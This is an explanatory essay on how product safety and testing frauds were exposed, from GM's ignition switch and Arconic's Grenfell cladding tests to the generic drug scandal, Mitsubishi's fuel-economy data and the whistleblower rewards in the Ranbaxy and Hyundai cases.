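Brooke Melton, 29, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and skidded into another vehicle. A spring-loaded pin in the Cobalt's ignition switch, the detent plunger, was supposed to hold the key in the "run" position. In the early switches the pin offered too little resistance, so a knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key to "accessory". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

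GM's engineers had known about the stalling for years. One of them had approved the switch although it fell short of GM's specification. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM later hired to investigate, writes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that in February 2005 GM told dealers, but not owners, that customers should remove unessential items from their key chains. GM also rejected an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar per car.

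Valukas (2014, in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*) testified to the Senate that the engineers did not regard a stall as a safety problem, and that those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that it disabled the airbags. If that is right, GM was negligent at this stage but was not yet deceiving anyone about the airbags.

Melton's parents sued. In October 2012 their lawyer, Lance Cooper, contacted Mark Hood, an engineer who specialised in failed parts. *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), published by NSPE, an American engineers' society, describes the work. A mechanic had first suspected the power steering, but data from the airbag module and further tests ruled that out. Hood then noticed that a switch from a 2005 Cobalt turned more easily than a replacement from a dealer. He collected more switches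 from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, measured them, X-rayed them and took them apart, and found that the newer ones had a different plunger.

In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the original switch, authorised the stronger version without changing the part number. GM's investigators therefore believed that every model year had the same switch, and spent years trying to explain why the accident data differed so much between older and newer cars. A GM chronology that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) later published records the new plunger and spring with the note "No P/N change".

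Cooper presented Hood's evidence in depositions in April 2013. DeGiorgio testified that he knew nothing about the changes and had never authorised Delphi, the supplier, to make them, according to WTOP, a Washington radio station. He had also told GM's safety engineers that he had not changed the switch. Both denials were false, though it is harder to establish whether he was lying or had forgotten. GM's engineers confirmed the change that November, CTV News reported.

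Legal discovery was therefore only partly responsible for exposing the deception. GM's documents showed Cooper that engineers had known about the slipping key long before Melton's crash. But the decisive evidence came from parts anyone could have bought at a scrapyard, and the witness who should have explained them gave a false answer under oath. Hood says the family never obtained proof of the April 2006 change during the lawsuit. It emerged only after the recall.

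### What the safety regulator already had

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before they go on sale. Carmakers must tell the agency about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. A carmaker can therefore deceive NHTSA by not reporting a defect it knows about.

According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), NHTSA had evidence of its own by 2007: a state trooper's report that linked the airbags to the ignition switch, and three investigations it had commissioned into Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed. One of the commissioned reports also explained the possible link. But in November 2007 the agency declined to open a formal investigation, because the failure rate did not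 look higher than in similar cars. The French health agency had found its figures on PIP implants reassuring in much the same way.

NHTSA later said that GM had concealed information critical to its investigation. This is a fair complaint about the later years, but the agency already had the trooper's report. The committee's majority staff found that NHTSA had not understood how newer airbag systems worked. GM's engineers had made a similar mistake, so the agency was poorly placed to correct them.

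### Negligence, then concealment

GM recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014, ten months after the depositions, and more than two million by the end of March. The House held its first hearing on 1 April. The documents it published included slides by McSwain Engineering (2014), Hood's firm, so the public could now see evidence produced for a private lawsuit. At a second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, pointed out that GM had investigated the airbags for more than seven years without taking two switches apart. He also asked whether GM's lawyers had withheld information in earlier lawsuits, a question Valukas's report had not settled, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

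Valukas and his colleagues interviewed more than 230 witnesses, collected over 41 million documents, and found a pattern of incompetence and neglect, but no cover-up. Their independence was open to doubt. Insurance Journal (2014) described Valukas's firm as GM's outside counsel, and the next year prosecutors addressed their agreement with GM to Valukas and two colleagues as the company's lawyers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Verified Complaint*, 2015). Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that the report did not explain why GM passed over the safer plunger in 2001 (Ditlow, *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*).

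Cooper told reporters that the discovery documents contradicted Valukas: "It wasn't incompetence. It was a cover-up" (ABA Journal). Cooper was trying to win a claim for his clients, so he was not neutral either.

The 2015 agreement suggests that each was right about a different period. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect, and forfeited $900 million. By the spring of 2012 its staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), employees kept the matter outside the normal recall process and at least twice misled the agency about how promptly GM dealt with safety problems. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by the time of the agreement, but Courthouse News Service reported that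 the expert who ran its compensation fund counted 124.

Outsiders had connected the switch with the airbags by 2007, about five years before the concealment that GM admitted. Hood proved in 2013 that someone had changed the part. The first official action was the 2014 recall, which GM began without an order from any court or agency.

### The panels on Grenfell Tower

Arconic's panel, Reynobond 55 PE, was three millimetres of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet flat panels to a frame, or have a fabricator fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of its final report, describes what Arconic knew about each version.

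CSTB, the French national testing organisation for construction, tested both in December 2004. The European test involves burning at least three specimens and averaging the results to assign a class from A1 (best) to F. CSTB had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because the fire was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Arconic treated this as a freak result but did not repeat the test for more than six years.

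| Tests or classification | Riveted panels | Cassettes | What Arconic told the British certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Class B | Test stopped early, no class | The riveted result only, in 2007 |
| 2010 and 2011 | Class B | Test stopped early, later Class E | Nothing |
| July 2013 | Class C | Test stopped early, Class E | Nothing |
| January 2014 | Class E, at Arconic's choice | Class E | Nothing |
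| December 2014 | Class C | Class E | Nothing |

Even the good results for riveted panels were doubtful. In 2016 Claude Wehrle, whose team gave technical support to Arconic's sales staff, wrote to colleagues that the company had obtained Class B by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish what he meant, but it noted that the 2004 and 2010 tests used a 50-millimetre air gap behind the panel, while later ones used a more realistic 20 millimetres. It concluded that the 2004 test was probably unrepresentative in some respects.

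The certifier was the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products. The law did not require a BBA certificate, but Arconic's sales staff reported that housing projects always required one. Arconic's contract required it to disclose all its test data. In February 2007 the BBA asked on its form for data from the previous three years, and Arconic left out both of the 2004 tests. When the BBA asked in May for fire data on the polyethylene panel, Wehrle sent the riveted result as "the fire reaction certificate for our product". The inquiry found that he had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA.

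The BBA also accepted things it should have questioned. It agreed, at Arconic's suggestion, to certify the panel as it left the factory, regardless of how builders would fix it. CSTB had written that its Class B result applied only to riveted panels, but the BBA issued a certificate in January 2008 that covered both versions. The certificate stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", a British fire rating, although the BBA had no British test of the polyethylene version. The BBA relied on a test of a different product, a solid aluminium sheet, for the back of the panel. It had asked outside fire experts for advice on this, but then told them it no longer needed any.

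The BBA argued that a careful reader of the whole certificate would have seen that it had no such test. The inquiry called the wording misleading and blamed both organisations for it. If the BBA had asked for a cassette test, Arconic would have had to produce the failed one, pay for another, or lie outright.

In June 2011 the BBA confirmed the certificate for another three years. Wehrle received the BBA's report two days after CSTB told Arconic that the cassettes had failed again. For the next review, the BBA wrote to Arconic at least 12 times by January 2015 without getting the information it wanted. The BBA's contract allowed it to suspend the certificate for a breach, but the certificate stayed in force. The California regulators, by contrast, got their answer from Volkswagen by refusing to approve the next year's cars.

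### Emails, and witnesses who stayed in France

The inquiry could be so definite about Arconic's intentions, which no fire test could have shown, because it had the company's emails. In March 2010 Wehrle wrote that the cassettes' failure to reach Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!", and a senior executive replied that he should not even have mentioned it. That July Wehrle told a saleswoman that it was hard to put anything in writing because Arconic was "not clean".

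These documents were difficult to get. Arconic argued that France's 1968 Blocking Statute made it a crime to disclose commercial information for use in foreign proceedings. The police obtained many of the files from its French offices through two European Investigation Orders, which let investigators in one country gather evidence in another, and passed them to the inquiry. The chairman could order two former sales representatives in Britain to testify, but had no such power over employees in France and Germany. Wehrle and two others refused to testify, even after the French government had advised that the law did not appear to apply, although it could not promise them immunity.

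Arconic told the inquiry that designers were responsible for checking that the panels suited a building, but its failure to give them the test results weakens that argument. It also claimed that CSTB published the results on its website, but the inquiry found no European classification of the panel there before December 2014. Some customers did know the classification. Wehrle told a Spanish buyer in November 2011 that the cassettes were Class E, which the buyer described as "close to spontaneous combustion".

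Two insulation makers had also misled their customers. According to Inside Housing, the inquiry said Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, had used a "dishonest scheme" to enter the market for tall buildings. After failing a large-scale fire test in 2014, Celotex passed a second with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in the wall, then left the boards out of its published description. Kingspan kept citing a 2005 test of its K15 insulation after changing the product, although later tests of the new version had gone badly. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, issued certificates for both products.

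All three companies defended their roles when the report came out, according to Building Design's *Product manufacturers come out fighting after Grenfell Inquiry's damning verdict*. Kingspan has long said that K15 made up only 5% of the tower's insulation and that the builders used it without Kingspan's knowledge (Fox and O'Reilly, in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?*). This is relevant to Kingspan's share of the blame for the fire but doesn't address the complaint about the test.

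### Settlements that end the search

A family usually sues for compensation, and once the company pays, nobody has to hand over any more documents. GM settled with Melton's parents in September 2013, five months after the depositions and five months before the recall, so no jury heard Hood's evidence. The parents had the case reopened in 2014, alleging that GM had fraudulently withheld information (Claims Journal, *Lawyer Wants to Revive GM Ignition Switch Death Lawsuit*, 2014). It also ended in a settlement, this time on confidential terms, according to the family's lawyers, Beasley Allen (*Melton case settles after exposing GM defective ignition switch cover-up*).

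GM had also used confidential settlements before the recall. Bordas & Bordas' *Trial Lawyers Uncovered GM's Deadly Ignition Switch, but GM Refused to Listen*, an American law firm's article that draws on Valukas's report, says that lawyers in more than one case had given GM detailed evidence of the problem, and that GM settled some of these cases confidentially without fixing the cars. By 2011, GM's outside lawyers were warning that it might have to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Other owners of the same cars learned of the link between the switch and the airbags only in 2014.

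Secrecy probably explains only part of that delay, since NHTSA had evidence of the link by 2007 and did not pursue it. But confidential settlements made it harder for the next family's lawyer to learn that other airbags had failed in the same way. The families are hard to blame for accepting those terms, because they needed the money and had no duty to investigate GM for everyone else.

A company can't end a public inquiry by settling with one family. But governments seldom set up an inquiry before a disaster, and the Grenfell inquiry published its findings on Arconic almost 20 years after the first failed cassette test. Claude Schmidt, Arconic's president, agreed in his evidence that the result of that test would probably have stayed secret without the fire.

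## Generic drugs and cars: rival and partner companies that exposed cheating

Rival companies have a reason to look for cheating before anyone is hurt, because a dishonest competitor takes their sales. In the late 1980s Mylan, a generic drug maker in Pittsburgh, hired private detectives to find out why the FDA approved other companies' drugs faster than its own. The detectives found evidence that competitors were bribing FDA staff. The investigations that followed showed that some drug makers had also faked the tests that won them approval.

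### Mylan's place in the queue

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine whose patent has expired. Its maker can file a shorter application without repeating the original clinical trials, but must show, among other things, that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same active ingredient to the body at about the same rate and in the same amount. The first company to win approval usually keeps most of the generic market, so even a month's delay can be expensive.

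Mylan told a congressional hearing in May 1989 that the FDA had deliberately delayed five of its applications, according to *Mylan Diazepam Approval Was Delayed by FDA*, a report in the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet. In November 1984, Mylan had applied to sell clonidine. When the chemistry review was nearly finished, the FDA gave the application to a second chemist, who started again. She recommended approval, but her supervisor, Charles Chang, left the file on a shelf for two months and then gave it to a third chemist. Mylan got its approval in June 1987, 19 months after its competitor Par. A chemist elsewhere in the division took only nine months to review another Mylan application, for a combination of clonidine and a second drug.

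Slow reviews can have more innocent causes. Mylan said the FDA had held back its version of Valium for a month to approve several companies' versions on the same day. Another company, Barre National, testified that some of its reviews had been irregular but that it couldn't show that anyone had discriminated against it.

Mylan complained to the head of the generic drugs division, Marvin Seife, who refused to intervene. In March 1987 a former FDA reviewer told the company that competitors were paying for faster approvals. Mylan's detectives then photographed evidence that Chang was receiving valuable gifts. One of them searched the rubbish outside Chang's house and found torn copies of documents from an application by American Therapeutics, a competitor. In June 1988 Mylan took its evidence to a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell.

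The FDA had also received warnings. Seife testified that in December 1985 an anonymous caller had linked Chang to an American Therapeutics executive, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes "Two More" FDAers Being Investigated by U.S. Attorney*. Seife told the agency's ethics division, heard nothing more, and began sending that company's applications, and later those of several others, to other reviewers. This stopped Chang from favouring those companies directly, but he could still delay their competitors, and Seife admitted that he had not tried to find out which companies might be harmed.

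James Ritz, who investigated misconduct by FDA staff at the time, told an interviewer for the FDA (2001) that the agency had "glossed over" similar allegations around 1980. He also recalled that a Mylan representative had approached the FDA before going to Congress. Ritz and his colleagues wanted to interview the representative, but their director insisted on handling the matter himself, and they never learned what came of it.

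Chang pleaded guilty to two counts of racketeering over a free trip to Hong Kong and some furniture. He also admitted giving American Therapeutics information from other companies' files. Another reviewer, David Brancato, had accepted $4,300 in cash, and prosecutors charged a third over $1,000 in gift certificates for clothes. These sums were small for a market where one popular drug could bring in more than $100 million. Some reviewers were honest, including one who, according to Ritz, found $20,000 in an envelope a visitor had left on his desk and reported it immediately.

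### Brand-name drugs in generic capsules

Mylan had complained about favouritism, and its evidence was about bribes. The faked tests were discovered a year later, as investigators looked more closely at the industry.

Several companies sold copies of Dyazide, a blood pressure drug made by SmithKline. One of them, Vitarine, was already under FDA investigation when it admitted in 1989 that it had won approval by filling its own capsules with SmithKline's drug. The two products matched because the study had compared SmithKline's product "to itself", as Dingell put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*.

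The news alarmed Mark Perkal, chief scientist at PharmaKinetics, the Baltimore laboratory that had tested Vitarine's capsules. PharmaKinetics had also tested a copy of Dyazide for Bolar, then a leading generic drug company. On 23 June 1989 Perkal examined the leftover samples from Bolar's test and saw that their colour was closer to that of SmithKline's product than to that of Bolar's. Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* describes what happened next, based on the statement of facts in his criminal case.

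Two Bolar executives came to Baltimore on 27 June. They admitted the substitution and asked Perkal to let them replace the samples before the FDA collected them. He refused several times, and they threatened to withdraw their business, withhold money they already owed, and ruin the laboratory too if Bolar fell. Perkal said he would have to ask his rabbi, so all three flew to New York that day. The rabbi thought Bolar would not give up, and advised Perkal to keep his part in any switch as small as possible. One of the executives swapped the samples on 28 June, and FDA investigators collected the replacements on 30 June.

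Bolar might have got away with this if the laboratory's memos about the colour had not reached Dingell's subcommittee, which told the FDA about them on 1 August. Bolar still denied disguising the drug. It withdrew its version early in 1990, after about two and a half years on the market and $140 million in sales. The contractor had found the substitution within days of having a reason to look, then helped to hide it because it depended on Bolar for business.

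Par had beaten Mylan to approval for clonidine. In July 1989, Par recalled a drug after switching a sample during an FDA inspection. The drug was a copy of Maxzide, one of Mylan's brands, according to Pink Sheet's *Pars Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24*.

### Convictions and new rules

When the FDA inspected the largest generic drug manufacturers, at least seven of the top 20 showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*. Tests of the 30 leading generic drugs found none dangerous. Ritz remembered problems at all 30 companies inspected but couldn't say that all had committed fraud. By July 1991, the FDA had found that 11 companies had falsified data in their applications, according to its *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).

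Bolar pleaded guilty to 21 violations in 1991 and paid $10 million in fines. It had also kept a second set of records to show inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996). Totals for the whole scandal vary. Lachman Consultants (2014), a firm that advises drug companies, counts 22 companies and 70 people convicted. Ritz estimated 35 companies and 140 prosecutions of individuals by the time he retired in 1999, but he counted some people more than once and seems to have included later cases against brand-name manufacturers.

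In 1990 the FDA began requiring whoever carried out a bioequivalence test to keep reserve samples, a reform aimed directly at Bolar's trick. The manufacturer has to send the whole supply to the laboratory, which picks at random what to test and what to keep. A manufacturer can still send the wrong drug, but it can't easily replace the evidence later. FDA inspectors often find that laboratories don't follow the rule. According to FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), many laboratories return the reserve samples to the manufacturer, which defeats the purpose of keeping them.

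The agency also began to inspect more factories before approving their drugs. Pink Sheet reported that, in one early group of 347 applications, its district offices chose to inspect for 180 and advised against approving 123 of those. Not all of these cases were frauds, but the FDA had apparently been missing a good deal by relying on paperwork.

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to ban people from the drug industry if they had been convicted of certain crimes, and to bar convicted companies from applying to sell generic drugs. By 2008 it had banned 71 people, 32 of them over this scandal, but no companies, according to *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FDA still couldn't check every figure it received. "The drug approval process is based on a system of trust," said David Read, who chaired its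 task force on these bans, in an FDA article.

### Nissan and Mitsubishi

Nissan was both a customer and a competitor of Mitsubishi Motors. From 2013 Mitsubishi built very small cars for the Japanese market, sold some under its own name, and supplied the rest to Nissan. Because Mitsubishi had developed the cars, it also ran the fuel-economy tests and obtained the government approvals.

A car on rollers doesn't have to push through the air, and its tyres don't meet the resistance of a real road. The tester therefore sets the rollers to imitate both, using a figure called the running resistance, which Mitsubishi determined itself. If this figure is too low, the engine has less work to do and the car appears to use less fuel.

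When Nissan started developing its next generation of small cars, it measured the fuel consumption of the existing ones for reference and got different results. It asked Mitsubishi to review the running resistance, according to a Mitsubishi statement published by Motown India. Mitsubishi investigated and announced on 20 April 2016 that employees had intentionally falsified the data (Kageyama 2016). This affected 625,000 cars, three-quarters of which Nissan had sold under its own name.

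Nissan therefore exposed a fraud that embarrassed it too, and it had to stop selling the cars for more than two months. But it was in a better position to expose cheating than most competitors. It had an ordinary engineering reason to test the cars, and Mitsubishi could hardly ignore a question from their largest buyer. Nissan also didn't need to prove that anyone had lied, because Mitsubishi's own inquiry proved it.

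Within a week, Mitsubishi admitted that it had used improper test methods for 25 years, according to Fortune (2016). Any carmaker could have bought a Mitsubishi and tested it during that time. Once the transport ministry knew which company to investigate, it did its own investigation and found that Mitsubishi had overstated the fuel economy of eight more models. In August, the ministry ordered the company to stop selling them in Japan (Toh, 2016).

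Nissan later bought 34% of Mitsubishi, whose market value had halved in the week after the admission. These events don't show that Nissan asked its question in order to buy the stake cheaply, though a sceptic could suggest it.

### Great Wall and BYD

In May 2023 the Chinese carmaker Great Wall Motor said it had reported its rival BYD to the authorities. It claimed that two of BYD's plug-in hybrids, the Qin Plus and the Song Plus, had unpressurised fuel tanks and might release more petrol vapour than the law allowed. In an ordinary car, a charcoal filter catches the vapour and the engine burns it. A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery for days, so the filter may fill up unless a pressurised tank holds the vapour in. Great Wall also made hybrids, so it understood the problem and knew what a pressurised tank cost.

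BYD denied breaking the rules. It objected that Great Wall had bought and kept the test cars itself, and that they had been driven only a few hundred kilometres instead of the 3,000 the standard required. These are reasonable objections to the test, but they don't show that the cars would have passed a proper one. A regulator could have settled the question by buying a few cars and testing them correctly. No public ruling seems to have followed, so the accusation remains unproven.

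### Why competitors often stay silent

Competitors have advantages over a certifier because they know what a product should cost and how well it can work, own the test equipment, and see the effects of cheating in their own sales. SmithKline's American sales of Dyazide fell from $320 million in 1987 to $153 million in 1988, after the copies appeared, according to Pink Sheet. Mylan could see that its approvals were late without knowing anything about the bribes.

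But a company that complains still has to deal with the certifier afterward. Mylan said an FDA employee had told the company that its Puerto Rico factory would never get approval. Barr Laboratories testified at the same hearing, and an FDA inspector arrived at its main factory that afternoon. The visit may have been a coincidence, but Dingell demanded the names of everyone at the agency who had known about it in advance. A company with a dozen applications waiting could sensibly decide not to complain about one unfair delay.

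Mylan's shares rose 173% in 1989, and newspapers presented it as the honest company in a corrupt industry. But the FDA approved only three of its generic drugs that year, down from eight in the year before the scandal, according to Pink Sheet. The FDA had almost stopped approving generics from any company, so the drop isn't good evidence that the agency was retaliating against Mylan.

Companies may also keep quiet about another company's cheating because they have something to hide. A complaint can lead the regulator to investigate the whole industry, as happened with generic drugs. Bolar and Vitarine had each passed off SmithKline's drug as their own, so neither could safely have reported the other. Prosecutors later charged them with conspiring to fix the price of their copies. Nissan did question Mitsubishi's figures, but two years later it had to report improper fuel-economy and emissions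 testing in its own factories (Nissan, 2018).

A competitor's complaint is also easy to dismiss as marketing. In August 1989 SmithKline wrote to pharmacists that the doubts about generic Dyazide confirmed the need to dispense the original, according to Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks Generic Substitution for Dyazide*. SmithKline was right about both Vitarine and Bolar, but a brand-name company would probably have written a similar letter about an honest copy, so pharmacists could learn little from it. Mylan and Nissan were more convincing because other people could check their findings. Mylan had photographs and documents, and Mitsubishi could repeat Nissan's measurement.

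It is harder to explain why no other carmaker exposed Volkswagen's diesels. Like the West Virginia engineers, they had the equipment to measure the cars' emissions on the road, and they had a strong reason to find out how Volkswagen met the American limit so cheaply. There is no direct evidence of what they knew or why they said nothing. One plausible reason is that many of their own diesels also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, as the ICCT reported in 2014, so calling for road tests would have invited regulators to test their cars too. Road measurements alone also would not have proved that Volkswagen was cheating.

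## Ranbaxy and Hyundai-Kia: insiders paid for their reports

Employees often know for certain what a competitor can only suspect, but they usually have more to lose by reporting it. To offset this risk, some American laws set up reward programs that pay informants a share of the resulting penalties. Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy, received about $48.6 million after reporting that the company invented test data. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, received $24.3 million for showing NHTSA, the US road safety agency, that the company had understated a dangerous engine defect.

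Thakur wrote to regulators 19 months before he learned that rewards existed, while Kim says he counted on one from the start. Only Kim's case therefore suggests that money can persuade someone to come forward, though the prospect of a reward may have helped keep Thakur involved for the remaining six years of his case.

### A lawsuit or a tip

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company in the government's name for getting public money by deception. The informant files the complaint under seal, so the company doesn't see it while the Justice Department investigates. If the department then takes over the case, the informant gets 15 to 25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, the informant can continue alone for 25 to 30%. The secrecy is temporary, and Thakur is named in the title of his case, *U.S. ex rel. Thakur v. Ranbaxy Laboratories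 Limited*, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* (2013), an article from the law firm Wiley.

A tip to an agency is simpler but gives the informant less control. Since December 2015 NHTSA has been able to pay for information about vehicle defects, or about breaches of the reporting rules, that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The information must be new to the agency and lead to penalties of more than $1 million, and the reward is 10 to 30% of the money collected. NHTSA decides whether to investigate, what settlement to accept and whether to pay a reward. If it drops the matter, the informant has no lawsuit to continue.

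### What Thakur's team found

Suspicion first arose outside Ranbaxy in 2004, when the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta Laboratories, a contractor that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and found identical results for different patients. Vimta has said it carried out the studies properly. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) used interviews and more than 1,000 confidential company documents to reconstruct what followed.

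That August, Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Thakur to compare the company's records with what it had told regulators around the world. Thakur's team had preliminary results within ten days. Of the 163 products that Brazil had approved since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight. Its scientists also said that managers had told them to substitute brand-name drugs for the company's own in bioequivalence tests, as Vitarine and Bolar had done in the 1980s.

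Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's American office, became suspicious without seeing any of this. Her slides showed that the blood-level curve for Ranbaxy's diabetes drug exactly matched the curve for the original, and she later noticed the same match for an acne drug. Even two batches from one factory differ slightly, so a perfect match suggested that somebody had made up the data. She repeatedly asked for the underlying figures but never got them.

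Late in 2004, Kumar told a board committee that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had some fabricated data. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and informing regulators. The directors did not support him, and he resigned within two days. Internal auditors later spent ten weeks in Thakur's department, and the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. Thakur, who says the company's IT staff planted the evidence, left in April 2005.

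### Eight years from the report to the plea

On 15 August 2005 Thakur wrote under a false name to the WHO and to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil, posing as a Ranbaxy scientist with poor English. Nobody replied. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official there arranged a conference call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug, this one for children. The official told Thakur that the approval predated his report and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

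Thakur's information made a large difference to the FDA's inspections. In December 2004, FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib and found nothing wrong. A second team went in February 2006 with a much better idea of what to ask for, and found that staff routinely discarded raw data and kept drug samples in test chambers without any record of what they were. The team found this even though the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice and Thakur had warned that senior managers were at the factory producing missing documents. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ranbaxy had decided between the two inspections to move production of its American drugs there.

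In the summer of 2006 the FDA stopped considering new drugs from Paonta Sahib, but those already on the market stayed on sale. Ranbaxy had won six new approvals in the nine months after Thakur first contacted the agency. Armed FDA investigators searched its American headquarters in February 2007, and in 2008 the agency blocked imports of 30 drugs from two Indian factories. In November 2011 it still let Ranbaxy keep the right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug. Ranbaxy sold $600 million worth in six months. A year later it had to recall millions of the pills because some contained glass particles, and by March 2013 the FDA had let it resume sales.

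The FDA says it acted appropriately on the evidence it had. Criminal cases take time, and one agent warned Thakur that the case could be lost on a technicality. Leaving the drugs on sale is harder to defend. The FDA's commissioner said in 2008 that the samples the agency had tested met their specifications, but its own tests had shown that Sotret, the acne drug, broke down long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy later admitted that it had sold substandard drugs, including Sotret.

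In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, according to the law firm Skadden (2013). Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle the civil claims, as HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) records. The federal government's share of the civil settlement was $231.8 million, and Thakur got about 21% of that. Prosecutors charged none of the company's executives.

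### Kim's 250 pages

In 2015 Kim joined the team at Hyundai that decides on recalls. That year the company recalled about half a million Sonatas in the United States and blamed manufacturing flaws for engines that could stall. Kim, citing an internal report, believed that the engine's design was also at fault. A design fault would have required Hyundai to repair many more cars, according to the Taipei Times (2017). In the worst failures, broken parts punctured the engine and leaking oil caught fire.

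Colleagues rebuffed him. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about this defect and nine others. Hyundai fired him that November for allegedly leaking trade secrets. It also filed a police complaint against him, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021). A South Korean government body ordered Hyundai to reinstate him, and the company did so while disputing the decision.

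NHTSA opened two investigations in May 2017. Its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* describes Kim's material as the "cornerstone" of the agency's case. Kim explained in several interviews how the Korean parent company decided on recalls, which testing in America would not have revealed. In the GM case, NHTSA had misunderstood evidence it already held, so an insider's explanation of the documents may be as useful as the documents themselves.

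In November 2020 NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had misreported the defect. NHTSA put the penalties at $210 million, but less than half of that was cash.

| Part of the penalty | Hyundai | Kia | Did it count towards Kim's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government | $54 million | $27 million | Yes |
| To be spent on the company's own safety measures | $40 million | $16 million | Only if the government later collects it |
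| Deferred, and due only under certain conditions | $46 million | $27 million | NHTSA would decide if it collected the money |

Kim asked for $41.1 million, which is 30% of the first two rows of the table. NHTSA refused because the law allows rewards only from money it has collected. It gave him the maximum, 30% of the $81 million in cash, which was about 12% of the headline penalty. NHTSA announced the award, its first, in November 2021.

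### The rule of 2024

NHTSA paid Kim before it had written detailed regulations. It published them in the Federal Register (2024) that December, and they took effect in January 2025. The agency then held off enforcing them until 20 March so the new administration could review them, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025).

Present and former employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim a reward, including those abroad, and so can directors and internal auditors. Car owners, journalists, campaign groups and university engineers like those who tested the Volkswagens cannot. The rule excludes information that an informant learned only from confidential legal advice, or obtained in a way that an American court finds criminal.

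With some exceptions, NHTSA must not disclose anything that could reasonably identify an informant, and a person can report anonymously through a representative. But the law gives this protection only to people who report dangers likely to cause death or serious injury. Critics objected that informants can't know beforehand how the agency will judge the danger. NHTSA replied that Congress had set this limit in the law, and that the agency generally intended to keep other informants' names confidential too.

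Hyundai, which had dismissed Kim, also commented on the draft. It wanted to disqualify informants whom foreign courts had convicted or found to have obtained their information unlawfully. Under that rule, someone in Kim's position, facing a police complaint in South Korea, might have lost the reward. NHTSA decided that only American convictions would count.

NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* lists only Kim's award, and there seem to have been no others by late 2026. The list may be out of date, though, because it appears beside advice that informants need no special form, and the 2024 rule changed that.

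### Does payment bring better reports?

Kim's account is the clearest evidence that payment works. He had learned of the American law in a Hyundai training course, and he told Reuters that the reward he expected outweighed what he had to sacrifice, according to NDTV's *Hyundai Whistleblower, $24 Million In Hand, Plans To Help Others Speak Up* (2021). He said this just after winning $24 million, so hindsight may have made him sound more confident than he was in 2016. But Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where informants can often sue under the False Claims Act, than in other industries.

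Large rewards may attract weak claims. Kim reported 32 problems to South Korean regulators, and in 2017 the transport ministry ordered recalls over five of them, according to Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). Many of the others may have been minor, or the ministry may not have finished with them. Either way, five proven defects justified the work of reading all 32 allegations. A weak tip earns nothing, and NHTSA requires informants to declare under penalty of perjury that they believe their information is true. The agency still has to spend time sorting good tips from bad ones.

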